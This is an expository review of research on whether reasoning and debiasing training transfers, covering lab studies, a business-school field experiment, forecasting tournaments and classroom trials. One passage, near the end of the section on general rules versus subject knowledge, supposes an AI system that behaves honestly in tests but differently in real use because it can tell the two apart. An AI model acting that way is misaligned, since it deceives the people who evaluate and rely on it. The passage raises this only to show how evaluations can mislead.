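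One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. Most students said something like "he's resting on his laurels". The statistical answer is that a player needs an exceptional year to win the award, and an exceptional year is usually followed by a more ordinary one. The share of students who gave this type of answer rose from 16% in the first week to 37% in the last. On a similar question about batting averages early in the season, it rose from 50% to 70%.

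The course made no difference on two other questions. One asked whether the better squash player should prefer a tie-breaker of one point or five. The answer is five, because luck matters less over more points. The other asked students to criticise a large study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance. Fong and colleagues say they have no explanation for these failures.

The survey had no comparison group of students who didn't take statistics, so other things students learned that semester might have contributed, though they seem unlikely to explain why so many more students mentioned chance when talking about baseball. The survey is still some of the best evidence that people can use a general rule without being reminded of it. But even on the rookie question, 63% of students at the end of the course gave no statistical answer.

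### Longer delays and untaught tasks

Fong and Nisbett (1991) taught people the law of large numbers with examples from either sport or ability testing, then tested them on both subjects, some immediately and others two weeks later. On the immediate test, it made no difference which subject people had studied. After two weeks, they did worse on the subject they hadn't studied than on the one they had, but still better than untrained people. Part of the apparent generality in the earlier experiments therefore came from testing people while the rule was fresh in their minds.

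In their published reply, *Statistical Reasoning*, Ploger and Wilson (1991) pointed out that the improvement was statistically significant but that most of the trained students still did not apply their training to the problems. Both can be true, because a rule can transfer often enough to raise the average even if most of the people who learned it don't apply it.

Training can transfer even when people don't know what it is for. Agnoli and Krantz (1989) found that a lesson using Venn diagrams reduced errors on new conjunction problems. In a master's thesis, Truong (2022) disguised the purpose of the training and found the same result. But the new problems involved the same kind of error that the training addressed.

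Aczel and colleagues (2015) tried to teach people about ten biases, partly by having them compare analogous cases. They tested 154 participants before the training and four weeks after it. One group only learned about the biases, and another got no training. Comparing cases improved performance only on problems that involved statistical principles, such as taking sample size into account. It didn't clearly help with biases like overconfidence or the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with something because you have already invested in it). This suggests that analogies work best when people can extract a definite rule from them.

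In the Netherlands, Anita Heijltjes, Lara van Peppen and their colleagues have run a series of experiments with students in higher education, several of them during ordinary classes. Explicit instruction with practice made students better at the kinds of reasoning problem they had studied, and they often kept those gains for weeks. Instruction without practice helped much less. Students generally showed no reliable improvement on kinds of problem that the lessons hadn't covered. The researchers tried several remedies, including asking students to explain their answers to themselves, mixing different kinds of problem during practice, and showing correct and faulty solutions side by side. None of them reliably improved performance on the untaught problems.

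The Dutch results seem to contradict the gumball experiments because the two teams measured different things. Fong and colleagues changed the subject from ballet to nursing and kept the rule the same. In the Dutch experiments, an untaught task usually called for a different rule, even if the task came from the same broad area of logic or statistics. Together, the results suggest that people can apply a specific rule to a new subject more easily than they can turn several specific rules into a general habit of careful thought.

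### Four cards and a course in logic

If rules transfer across subjects, formal logic should be the best thing to teach, because its rules apply to every subject. Psychologists have tested this with Peter Wason's card puzzle, which also appeared in the detective game.

Four cards lie on a table, showing A, B, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other"?

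You need to turn over the A and the 7, because an odd number on the back of the A or a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Very few people get this right. Many choose the 4, which doesn't help because the rule doesn't say what must be on the back of an even number.

The same people do well when the logic is identical but the content is familiar. If a shop requires a signature on the back of every receipt for more than $20, nearly everyone can see that they should check the receipts over $20 and the unsigned ones.

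Cheng and colleagues (1986) gave some people an intensive session on the logic of "if" and tested others who took a whole course in logic. Neither kind of training improved performance on the puzzle, according to Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*. But brief instruction about obligations did help, especially on versions of the puzzle that people could read as an obligation. An obligation has the form "if this happens, you must do that", so you find violations by checking the cases where the event happened and the cases where someone failed to act.

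The obligation rule is less general than the logical one, but it was more useful. An earlier experiment by Cheng and Holyoak helps to explain why. About 20% of people solved the original card puzzle, while about 60% solved an equally abstract version about permission: "If one is to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P." People already have some grasp of permissions and obligations, so a lesson can build on it. They seem to use the logician's "if" less naturally, even after a semester of practice. Having taken a course in formal logic is therefore weak evidence that someone will check the right cases in an informal argument.

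### What graduate students learn

Lehman and colleagues also measured the effect of much longer training. They tested first-year graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the University of Michigan, and tested many of them again two years later. Some questions were about statistics and research methods. One described a 35% rise in sightings of bald eagles during an annual bird watch and asked whether this showed there were more eagles. A student reasoning well would ask whether sightings of other birds had risen too, since more people might have been watching. Other questions, including versions of the card puzzle, tested if-then reasoning.

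The table gives pre-post effect sizes calculated from their test statistics. These are scaled by the spread of the individual changes, so they are not comparable with between-group effect sizes.

| Graduate subject | Students tested twice | Statistics and methods | If-then reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Medicine | 87 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Law | 77 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.33 |
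| Chemistry | 18 | under 0.24 (not significant) | under 0.24 (not significant) |

The pattern for statistics and methods makes sense because psychologists and doctors deal with causes that only sometimes produce their effects. They have to learn about samples and control groups, while lawyers and chemists mostly don't. The students had chosen their own subjects, which may have affected the result, but practice on the test can't explain it. A group of 129 other medical students took the test twice, about six weeks apart, and didn't improve as a group on these kinds of reasoning.

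In a partial replication at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), psychology students improved less than in the original study because more of them worked in fields close to natural science, such as physiological psychology. Those students improved little, while students of social, developmental and clinical psychology improved about as much as expected. Being two years older probably doesn't explain the improvement, since it should have helped both groups.

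The if-then results are weaker. Law, medicine and psychology students all improved significantly when retested, but the differences among these three groups and the chemistry students were not significant, so the study doesn't establish that law school improves if-then reasoning more than chemistry does. Eighteen chemistry students are also too few to rule out a modest gain.

Even the large effect in psychology took two years of graduate work, in which students criticised studies and designed their own. The students also knew they were taking a reasoning test, so we can't tell how often they would have used their training outside a test.

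### General rules or subject knowledge?

The psychologist Richard Nisbett, who co-wrote most of the studies of taught rules described here, concluded from them that people have abstract rules for reasoning and that even brief training can improve how they use these rules in everyday life. Nisbett, Fong and colleagues (1987) argued for this view in *Teaching reasoning*, against the prevailing pessimism in psychology. A later statement of the same view, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society*, claims that people can learn to apply such rules in less than an hour.

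On the other side, the cognitive scientist Daniel Willingham argues that thinking well about a question depends on what you know about it, so critical thinking isn't a skill you can learn once and use anywhere. Students who are told to look at an issue from several perspectives can't do so if they don't know enough to see what the other perspectives are. The educational psychologist John Sweller goes further. He thinks expertise consists largely of remembered knowledge about a particular field, and that schools should teach this knowledge instead of general problem-solving strategies.

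The gumball experiments are hard to reconcile with Willingham and Sweller's view that good thinking depends on subject knowledge. If that view were right, a lesson about an urn shouldn't improve people's reasoning about nurses, and examples about baseball shouldn't help with lotteries as much as examples about lotteries do. Another experiment by Fong and colleagues shows the problem more clearly. They described a businesswoman who returns to restaurants where she had an excellent first meal and is usually disappointed. Only 5% of students with no training in statistics suggested that the first meal might have been lucky, compared with 80% of a group of research scientists. The scientists probably didn't know more about restaurants than the students did, so subject knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference, although greater intelligence may.

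Willingham and Sweller could fairly reply that these problems need only knowledge that everybody has. But they would then be conceding that a general rule can help once people know the subject.

The logic course is a problem for Nisbett's view, because the rules of logic are as abstract as any. He answers that training works for "pragmatic" rules, which people already use in a rough way because they meet the same kinds of situation repeatedly. It is hard to say in advance which rules those are. Fong and colleagues suggest that brief training may work only for problems that some untrained people can already solve. But that doesn't explain why the results differed, since about 20% of untrained people gave statistical answers to the problems about personal impressions, where training helped, and about 20% solved the card puzzle, where logic training didn't.

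The tumour experiments are a problem for both sides because they show that neither knowing a rule nor knowing the subject guarantees that the rule will come to mind. Students who failed without a hint had already learned the principle in the form of a story. They also had enough medical knowledge, since most could solve the problem once they were given the hint.

Conceptual research usually requires both. Suppose that an AI system behaves honestly in 500 tests, and a researcher concludes that it will behave honestly when people rely on it. The law of large numbers supports this conclusion only if the tests are like a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system. Someone who has learned the rule well might think to ask whether the tests meet this condition. To answer, the researcher has to know things that a lesson with gumballs won't teach: how the developers chose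 the tests, whether the system can tell a test from ordinary use, and what it might gain from behaving differently in the two cases.

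## Trained judgment tested outside the laboratory

A researcher looking at 500 honest test results gets no reminder that a lesson about gumballs might help. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate who helped found the study of cognitive bias, thought that training in reasoning fails without such a reminder. He accepted that very long training might teach people to reason more carefully when something prompts them. But *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024) quotes what he added in a 2018 interview: "Unfortunately, the world doesn't provide cues." He thought most people forget the rules in the heat of an argument.

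Much of the laboratory evidence fits Kahneman's view. In the tumour experiments, most of the improvement came from a hint, and in the gumball experiments, the trained people also got a hint. The statistics students in the telephone survey used their training unprompted, but only after a semester-long course. To answer his objection, a study of short training needs an unannounced test some time after the training ends.

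Asking trainees whether the training helped is not enough to show that it transferred. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, asked people four weeks after training whether they remembered deciding anything differently because of it. Among those who had compared analogous cases involving statistical biases, 58% said yes, compared with 32% of those who had only learned about the biases. But people can misremember why they made a decision, or give the answer that looks good. In their review of this literature, *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) declined to count these answers as a measure of transfer.

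### A business case that nobody announced

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) hid their test in ordinary coursework. The business school HEC Paris offered 318 graduate students a free session of the detective game about the missing neighbour, telling them it could improve their managerial decisions. All but two volunteered. Each student chose one of the sessions held over 20 days and played for 80 to 100 minutes.

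The same students also had to solve a business case in one of their regular classes. The syllabus didn't mention the case, and the teachers who assigned it did not run the game sessions. Some students had already played the game by then, and the rest served as the untrained group. After dropping 26 students who weren't certain that the case was new to them, the researchers had 182 trained and 108 untrained students.

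In the case, each student leads a motor racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing means a large and certain loss. Racing pays well unless the engine fails, and the story makes racing look attractive. The decision has the same structure as the one to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after liftoff on a very cold morning in 1986.

The students get two charts, one showing the temperatures at which engines failed and the other showing the temperatures of races without a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six engines failed at temperatures spread between 12 and 24 degrees. On that chart alone, temperature doesn't seem to matter. But if the second chart shows fifteen races without a failure, all above 18 degrees, then the two charts together show that every race below 18 degrees ended in an engine failure. This morning it is 5 degrees.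 A student who already wants to race can conclude from the first chart that the worry about temperature is unfounded, and never compare the two charts.

This is a much harder test of transfer than another quiz. The case differs from the game in subject, room and form of answer, and nothing in it mentions bias. It is still a classroom exercise, with no real engine at stake. "Field" here means that the students were doing their normal coursework and did not know that anyone was measuring their bias.

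Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained students.

### How large the effect was

Of the 108 untrained students, 78 (72.2%) chose to race, which was the worse choice. Of the 182 trained students, 107 (58.8%) still did. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, a relative reduction of about 19%.

The printed version of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 29% in both its abstract and its discussion. None of the obvious ways of comparing the two groups produces that number, so it is probably an error. The abstract on the publisher's website now gives 19%, with no note of the change, but Sellier and colleagues repeated the 29% figure in their 2024 article for general readers.

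Korteling and colleagues report the correct figure at one point, but later write as if 19% of all the students had shown transfer, and conclude that this is too few to count as a substantial effect. The 19% is a share of the students who would otherwise have raced, and the net change as a share of all students is 13%.

The study's odds ratio of 0.549 corresponds to a between-group d of about 0.33, using the standard conversion for yes-or-no outcomes. That is close to the lower end of the plausible range for the game's effect in the Pittsburgh experiments, so the result is believable. It is also imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 24 percentage points, and the difference would not have been statistically significant if four of the trained students who withdrew had raced instead. The researchers did not preregister their analysis by publishing a plan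 for it before seeing the data.

### Did the better students train first?

The students chose their own training dates. If the keener or more careful students chose early sessions, they would have been overrepresented in the trained group, and that group might have made better decisions even without training.

One result suggests that the groups differed. After the case, everyone took a cognitive reflection test, which has three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, like the one about the price of an apple. Trained students got 2.44 right on average and untrained students 2.18, a statistically significant difference. More reflective people may have signed up early, or the game may have made the trained students more reflective, since they played it before taking the test.

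Either way, the difference doesn't seem to explain the result. Students' reflection test scores, grades and business school admission test scores did not predict who chose to race, and the effect of training remained significant when the researchers adjusted for all three. Another 22 students in the untrained group had booked a session but failed to turn up, and may have been less conscientious, but excluding them did not change the result in any important way.

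The better reply is to compare students who trained just before the case with those who trained just after it. If the case fell on a Wednesday, a student who had booked the game for Tuesday is probably much like one who had booked it for Thursday, and neither knew the case was coming.

| Students included | Untrained who raced | Trained who raced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 290 | 72.2% | 58.8% | 13 points |
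| Played within 3 days of the case (94) | 72.7% | 48.0% | 25 points |
| Played within 2 days of the case (75) | 76.0% | 48.0% | 28 points |
| Played within 1 day of the case (50) | 85.7% | 50.0% | 36 points |

If selection had produced the effect, the effect should have shrunk as the students became more alike, but it grew. The last row is weak evidence by itself, because the percentages and test statistics imply that it compares 36 trained students with only 14 untrained ones, 12 of whom raced. The rows are also not independent, since each group contains the next. But the three-day comparison has a reasonable sample size, and together with the other checks it makes selection an unlikely explanation for the whole effect.

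### Did the effect last?

The narrow comparisons help with selection, but they raise a question about retention. The average gap of 18 days between game and case is weaker evidence that the lesson lasted than it seems, because the trained students fell into two separate groups. Of these students, 125 played the game no more than 11 days before the case, and the other 57 played it 43 to 52 days before.

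Sellier and colleagues compared the short-delay group, in which 56.8% raced, with the long-delay group, in which 63.2% did. The difference was not significant, so they concluded that the effect had not weakened. But a claim of retention requires comparing the long-delay group with the untrained students, which the article doesn't do. Among the untrained students, 72.2% raced, 9 points more than in the long-delay group. The confidence interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 24, so the result is compatible with both full retention and no retention. A study would need more than 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 9-point difference.

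The published percentages also allow a finer breakdown, which the article doesn't give.

| When students played the game | Students | Chose to race |
|---|---|---|
| Not before the case | 108 | 72% |
| Up to 3 days before | 50 | 48% |
| 4 to 11 days before | 75 | 63% |
| 43 to 52 days before | 57 | 63% |

Much of the benefit seems to come from students who had played the game within the previous three days. Those who had played it earlier did somewhat better than the untrained students, but not significantly, even if we combine the last two rows. This division was made after the fact, and the difference between recent and earlier players could be chance (p is about 0.07). Still, the experiment does not prove that an hour or so of training improves decisions two months later.

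Hardly anyone in the long-delay group's class could have been untrained, apart from those who missed their session. The game sessions ran for only 20 days, so students who solved the case at least 43 days after playing must have done so after all the sessions had ended. Comparing them with the untrained group therefore largely means comparing one class with other classes, and any difference between the classes could hide retention or be mistaken for it.

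### Better reasoning or more caution?

Students had to justify their decisions in writing, and two raters who didn't know which students had been trained counted the arguments. Trained students gave fewer reasons for racing than untrained students, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07. They did not give significantly more reasons against it (1.23 compared with 1.08).

This result is slightly odd, because the game teaches people to look for evidence against their hypothesis. The decisive evidence was in the temperature charts, so if the trained students had looked for such evidence, we would expect them to discuss temperature more. Yet their answers gave it no more attention than the untrained students' answers did. The measure is crude, because a student could also mention temperature to dismiss it. And as Sellier and colleagues point out, what people write after making a decision may not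 be what led them to it.

Another possibility is that the game made people more cautious in general. The cautious choice happened to be the right one in this case, so a student who had merely become nervous about bold decisions would look unbiased. The researchers found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that confidence didn't account for the difference in choices. This is only weak evidence against the caution explanation, because someone can be confident that they don't want to take a risk. A more convincing check would be a second version of the case in which the charts show that racing is safe and the story makes withdrawing look attractive. If the training reduced bias, trained students should then be more willing to race than untrained students.

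Korteling and colleagues suspect that players learned a "trick" of looking for disconfirming evidence whenever someone hands them a hypothesis to test, and that this did not change their wider tendency to favour their own beliefs. This is a weak objection to transfer, because a trick that people learn from a story about corporate fraud and use on engine failures a few days later has transferred, and it would be worth having. The objection is fair when applied to stronger claims, because the engine-failure case presents students with a clear choice and two charts, whereas in most arguments a person first has to notice that they have been treating a hypothesis as a fact.

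Korteling and colleagues screened 52 papers on debiasing and found 12 that tested either retention after at least two weeks or transfer to realistic behaviour in a new setting. Only the racing experiment tested transfer. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence that debiasing training helps people make better decisions in real life. In 2024 Sellier and colleagues still described their findings as limited to a single field experiment and asked for replications in other areas. The case and the data are public, but the game is proprietary, so an independent team can't simply repeat the study.

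### Training national risk analysts

*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of people whose judgments have larger consequences. Every five years, these analysts estimate how likely their country is to suffer disasters such as floods, pandemics and nuclear accidents, and how bad these would be. At a conference in 2022, the researchers tested 71 analysts from one European country, more than half of the country's total. They also tested 118 master's students in related subjects.

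This study uses the racing case again, this time as part of the lesson. Participants answered questions about confirmation bias and the bias blind spot, listened to a 15-minute lecture on biases, worked through the case together, and then answered a second set of similar questions. The training took about 40 minutes. Some questions were about everyday subjects and others were about risks such as terrorism.

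The 56 analysts and 116 students who completed both tests showed less confirmation bias after the training. The test statistic implies a pre-post d of roughly 0.35, far below the 1.09 for players of the detective game on the day they played, though the two groups did not take identical tests. Analysts and students improved about equally, and they improved as much on risk questions as on everyday ones. After the training, analysts still gave the biased answer about a third of the time even on the set of questions where they did best.

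We can't use these results to answer Kahneman, because everyone took the second test in the same session as the lecture and knew what it was about. There was also no untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The researchers gave half the participants the two sets of questions in reverse order, which rules out an easier second set as the explanation but doesn't rule out practice. Practice can matter on tests of this kind. In an experiment that Korteling and colleagues describe, people who had watched a video unrelated to bias scored as less biased eight weeks later than they had just after watching it.

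The most useful finding concerns the bias blind spot, the tendency to rate oneself as less biased than other people. Analysts and students both showed it, and the training reduced it only a little. People's ratings were unrelated to how much confirmation bias they showed, and those who became more modest about their own bias were not the ones who became less biased. A course that judges its success by how biased its graduates say they are may therefore not be measuring whether it reduced their bias.

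The analysts started with less confirmation bias than the students, even on questions unrelated to risk. Heerma van Voss and colleagues take this as evidence that professional experience reduces bias more widely than psychologists had thought. They may be right, but the government selected these analysts and may have chosen people who already reasoned well.

Nobody tested whether the training made risk assessments more accurate. The training could not have improved the assessment the analysts had been working on, because the conference marked that assessment's publication.

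### Scoring a forecast

A risk assessment is a kind of forecast, and forecasts have one great advantage over business cases as a test of judgment. Nobody has to write the answer key, because events supply it. From 2011 the US intelligence research agency IARPA, which also paid for the detective game, ran a series of forecasting tournaments that used a measure called the Brier score. For each possible outcome, you take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Then you add up the squares:

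Brier score = sum over all outcomes of (forecast − result)²

Suppose someone is asked whether Bashar al-Assad will lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2016, and gives him a 60% chance of staying and a 40% chance of going. He stayed, so the score is

(0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32

If he had gone, the score would have been 0.72. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 on every question with two outcomes.

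Forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they really think. If the likelier outcome on each of many questions has a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% every time will average 0.42, while one who always says 50% or always says 90% will average a worse 0.50. The score is a good test of training against bias because it penalizes overconfidence as well as excessive caution.

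### An hour of training in the Good Judgment Project

Five university teams competed in the tournaments. The Good Judgment Project, led by psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, won. It collected more than a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on over 500 questions. It also gave a short training module to some volunteers, chosen at random, and compared them with a control group.

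According to the course notes *Better forecasting*, the volunteers trained in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development for less than an hour in each of the four years. Scenario training taught them to check that their probabilities added up to 100%, examine their assumptions, identify what was driving events, and imagine the best and worst cases. Probabilistic training developed into a module called CHAMPS KNOW, which combined advice on avoiding biases with advice on understanding politics.

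One of its lessons was to begin with a comparison class. Before thinking about Assad in particular, a forecaster would ask how often rulers in the middle of a civil war lose power within a year. If one in ten did, the forecaster could sensibly start at 10% and adjust for whatever was special about Syria. Like the law of large numbers in the gumball experiments, this is a definite rule that people can apply to almost any subject.

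In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than the control group's across the four years. The effect was consistent, held over months, and appeared on questions about many countries and topics that the lesson could not have covered. No other short training in this field has such a good record. *Better forecasting* says there is limited evidence that training people to overcome bias improves their decisions, and calls this study a rare exception. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, which describes the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's attempts to improve its own staff's forecasting, calls the study especially compelling.

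A gain of 6% to 11% in score can mean only a small change in the forecaster's probabilities. A forecaster who gives the correct outcome a probability of 60% scores 0.32. Improving that score by 6% would require a probability of about 61%, and improving it by 11% would require about 62%. But nobody can get a perfect score on questions that are truly uncertain. In the example with the true chance of 70%, the best possible forecaster beats someone who always says 50% by only 16%. An hour of training may therefore do quite a lot relative to what is achievable.

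Training was only one reason the project won the tournament. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, also credit teams and prediction markets that rewarded rigorous thinking, the grouping of the best forecasters into elite teams, and better formulas for combining forecasts. People who cite the project's overall results as evidence for training are crediting it with the effects of these other factors too.

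Chang and colleagues also found that practice and cognitive ability each contributed to accuracy, largely independently of training. Tournament practice is unusually informative because forecasters make numerical predictions and later receive scores. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's calibration experiments, people learned almost everything from their first round of such feedback, so years of it might not keep helping. Yet the project's top 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, became more accurate after their selection, when regression to the mean should have made them look worse. They were also working in elite teams by then, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

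The module contained many pieces of advice, and Chang and colleagues leave it to future research to find out which ones helped on which kinds of question. This gap matters to anyone who wants to borrow from the module. If most of the benefit came from the advice about comparison classes, the module would help little with questions about unprecedented events, which have no obvious comparison class.

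The tournaments don't resolve Kahneman's objection either. Being asked for the probability of an event by a certain date is a strong reminder to think about probabilities, and the forecasters knew someone would score their answers. The project shows that brief training can improve judgment on new subjects over a long period when people know they are using the skill. The racing experiment tested people who didn't know this, but over a much shorter period and with one decision per person.

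### Did trained forecasters just try harder?

People who receive special training may feel that more is expected of them and put in more time. This possibility is worth taking seriously because *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), another study from the project, found that training predicted accuracy, but so did the time forecasters spent deliberating and how often they updated their forecasts. The best forecasters also saw forecasting as a skill that demands sustained effort and constant attention to the news.

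A little extra effort could produce the whole gain. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the final score is the average over those days. A forecaster who gives the correct outcome 60% on the first day and never looks at the question again scores 0.32. Another also starts at 60%, but reads the news after 50 days and moves to 65%. The second forecaster scores 0.32 for the first half and 0.245 for the second, for an average of about 0.28, which is 12% better. One small revision per question therefore improves the score by slightly more than the largest benefit that Chang and colleagues attribute to training.

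The module advised people to revise their forecasts, so if trained people revised more often, the training was working as intended. It hardly matters to an intelligence agency whether its forecasters improved by reasoning well or by reading more newspapers. But this kind of effort probably depends on the tournament, where people have scores to improve and rivals to beat, and there is little reason to expect them to keep it up in other work.

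Two comparisons would help separate the explanations. The first would use only each person's initial forecast on a question, before any revisions. The second would give the control group a lesson that was equally long and flattering but useless for forecasting. If the trained group still did better in both comparisons, the case for improved reasoning would be much stronger. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for conceptual research, where the news seldom provides evidence and a person can revisit the same argument many times without noticing what is wrong with it.

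## Critical-thinking courses and degree programmes

A critical-thinking course lasts a term and a degree takes years, so students can apply a rule dozens of times and find out where they went wrong, which an hour of forecasting advice leaves little time for. But universities seldom assign students to courses at random, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the teaching from existing differences between students who sign up and those who don't.

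### Five rules in one semester

Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical thinking classes can reduce common biases*, studied a critical-thinking class in the philosophy department of a large American state university. Along with other material, the class taught five rules:

- Don't infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- After an extreme result, expect a more ordinary one (regression to the mean).
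- When deciding what to do next, ignore costs you can't recover (sunk costs).
- Before you take or reject an option, compare it with the best alternative (opportunity costs).
- Don't expect chance to make up for a run of luck (the gambler's fallacy).

The teacher introduced each rule with a case so easy that most students applied the rule without help. In the case for opportunity costs, a person who may keep one of three envelopes opens the first, finds $5 and takes it without looking in the other two. Students explained what was wrong with this, put the rule into words and committed to it in front of the class. They also got a rhyme to help them remember each rule, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses" for regression to the mean.

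For the rest of the semester, the students practised on harder cases. A student who had agreed that getting a pimple the day after eating a candy bar doesn't show that chocolate causes acne might still judge the death penalty by their politics. The teacher would then remind them of the chocolate example, and they would usually admit the mistake. Problems on different rules were mixed together, so students had to work out which rule applied. This gave them practice at noticing that something they already knew was relevant, the step where most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed.

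Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students in two of these classes with 284 students in three other introductory philosophy classes that didn't teach the rules. Everyone answered the same questions at the start and end of the semester. Each question gave some facts and a conclusion, and students rated how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). In one question, crime in Moldova falls by 3% in the two years after a new law, and the conclusion is that the law reduced crime. The rating should be low, since crime might have fallen anyway. Sixteen months later, the researchers emailed everyone new questions about the same five rules.

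In the table, lower ratings are better. The d values are between-group effect sizes calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Error | Trained, start → end | Untrained, start → end | d at end | Trained / untrained, 16 months | d at 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause from correlation | 4.34 → 2.73 | 4.54 → 4.65 | 1.29 | 3.39 / 4.98 | 0.97 |
| Regression to the mean | 4.52 → 2.04 | 4.74 → 4.96 | 2.08 | 3.18 / 4.25 | 0.64 |
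| Sunk costs | 5.37 → 1.41 | 5.53 → 5.55 | 2.80 | 1.86 / 4.17 | 1.32 |
| Opportunity costs | 5.38 → 2.24 | 5.38 → 5.65 | 1.98 | 2.32 / 4.95 | 1.52 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.19 → 2.15 | 2.30 → 2.66 | 0.28 | 1.86 / 2.52 | 0.36 |

The class greatly reduced four of the five errors. It had no significant effect on the gambler's fallacy, probably because the question was so easy that most students got it right before the course.

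Bishop and colleagues report that effects above d = 0.80 lasted at least 16 months. Their d values for the follow-up, 0.83 to 1.06, come from a test of whether the two groups' scores changed differently across all three occasions, so they combine the gain at the end of the semester with what remained later. In the last column of the table, which uses only the follow-up scores, three of the effects are still above 0.80. The effect for regression to the mean is 0.64, with a confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.1, which is smaller but still large after 16 months.

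### How closely the questions resembled the lessons

Some of the questions come close to testing recall of the rule. In the follow-up question on sunk costs, a country has lost many lives and much money in four years of war, and students judge whether those losses are a factor in favour of continuing. The class had taught that such losses are never a factor in favour of anything, so a student who remembers that sentence can answer without thinking about the war.

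The first question on opportunity costs has a different problem. Its argument is that a company shouldn't sign a contract because the contract will cost $50,000 more than it brings in. The researchers count this as a weak argument because every alternative might be worse. But an untrained student could reasonably assume that the company loses nothing by not signing. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore exist because the trained students learned what this teacher counted as a complete argument.

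The follow-up question on causation is a better test. A state introduces rules against water pollution, pollution is unchanged a year later, and the conclusion drawn is that the rules had no effect. People are tempted to rule out a cause because nothing changed, although pollution might have risen without the rules, whereas the Moldova question tempts them to infer a cause from a change. Trained students still did better, which suggests that they understood why the principle holds, unless they had also practised this version in class.

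Bishop and colleagues also checked whether students had merely learned to rate every argument lower. They repeated the Moldova question with an extra fact, that crime fell by only 1% in similar countries without such a law. At the end of the semester, trained students rated the argument 2.73 without this comparison and 3.97 with it. Untrained students rated it 4.65 without the comparison and 4.24 with it, so they rated the argument lower when the evidence for it was better. The trained students had learned what a comparison adds, but they were also slightly harsher than the untrained students on sound arguments, and their 3.97 is just under 4, the lowest rating the researchers counted as correct.

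Only 94 of the 397 students answered the follow-up, 28 of them trained. The response rate was similar in the trained and untrained groups (25% and 23%), and the trained students who answered had done about as well at the end of the semester as the trained group as a whole. So there is no sign that only the best learners replied. But students who still thought about the class may have been more willing to answer an email about it, and nobody knows how the students who didn't answer would have scored.

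Students chose their own classes, but the two groups began with similar scores, and a difference in motivation seems unlikely to explain a four-point gap on sunk costs. A bigger problem is that one of the three researchers taught both training classes. The follow-up questions also came from the same people in the same format as before, so former students could easily guess the test's purpose. An earlier study of 395 students by the same team found improvements on the same four errors up to 19 weeks after the class. This makes a fluke unlikely, but it doesn't show that another teacher would get the same results.

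This is strong evidence that people can retain a specific rule for more than a year if they practise it for a semester. It isn't evidence of a general improvement in reasoning, since every question concerned a rule the class had taught. None of the rules concerned confirmation bias. *Overcoming cognitive biases to develop students' critical thinking skills* (Mayenson Bremnes, Betrancourt and Sander, 2026) reports on a 12-week course for 92 fifth-graders that covered confirmation bias, inferring causes from correlations and trusting authorities too readily. The children improved on 14 of 16 tests, including confirmation bias in two of the set-ups, but these tests were also about errors the course had covered.

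### Health claims in East African schools

Researchers can avoid self-selection by assigning whole schools at random. The Informed Health Choices project has done this in East Africa with lessons on how to judge claims about medical treatments. For example, if a neighbour says a herb cured his cough, a child should know that one person's story is weak evidence, because the cough might have gone away without the herb.

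In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020) followed up a trial in 120 Ugandan primary schools. In half of them, teachers attended a two-day workshop and then taught 10- to 12-year-olds from a textbook built around a comic story. The other schools carried on as usual. In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*, Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues (2025) followed up a later trial in 80 Kenyan secondary schools, where teachers used digital materials and students had no textbook.

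| | Uganda, primary | Kenya, secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons | 9 of 80 minutes | 10 of 40 minutes |
| Ideas taught | 12 | 9 |
| Passed at end of term, with lessons | 69% | 62% |
| Passed at end of term, without | 27% | 34% |
| Passed after a year, with lessons | 80% | 53% |
| Passed after a year, without | 52% | 32% |
| Took the test after a year, with / without lessons | 62% / 45% | 74% / 72% |

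To pass, students had to get about half the answers right on a multiple-choice test. The bar was low, since guessing would average 39% correct in Uganda and 33% in Kenya. Far fewer students reached the higher score that the researchers called mastery. After a year, 29% of the taught children in Uganda did, compared with 5% of those who weren't taught. In Kenya, the figures were 12% and 2%.

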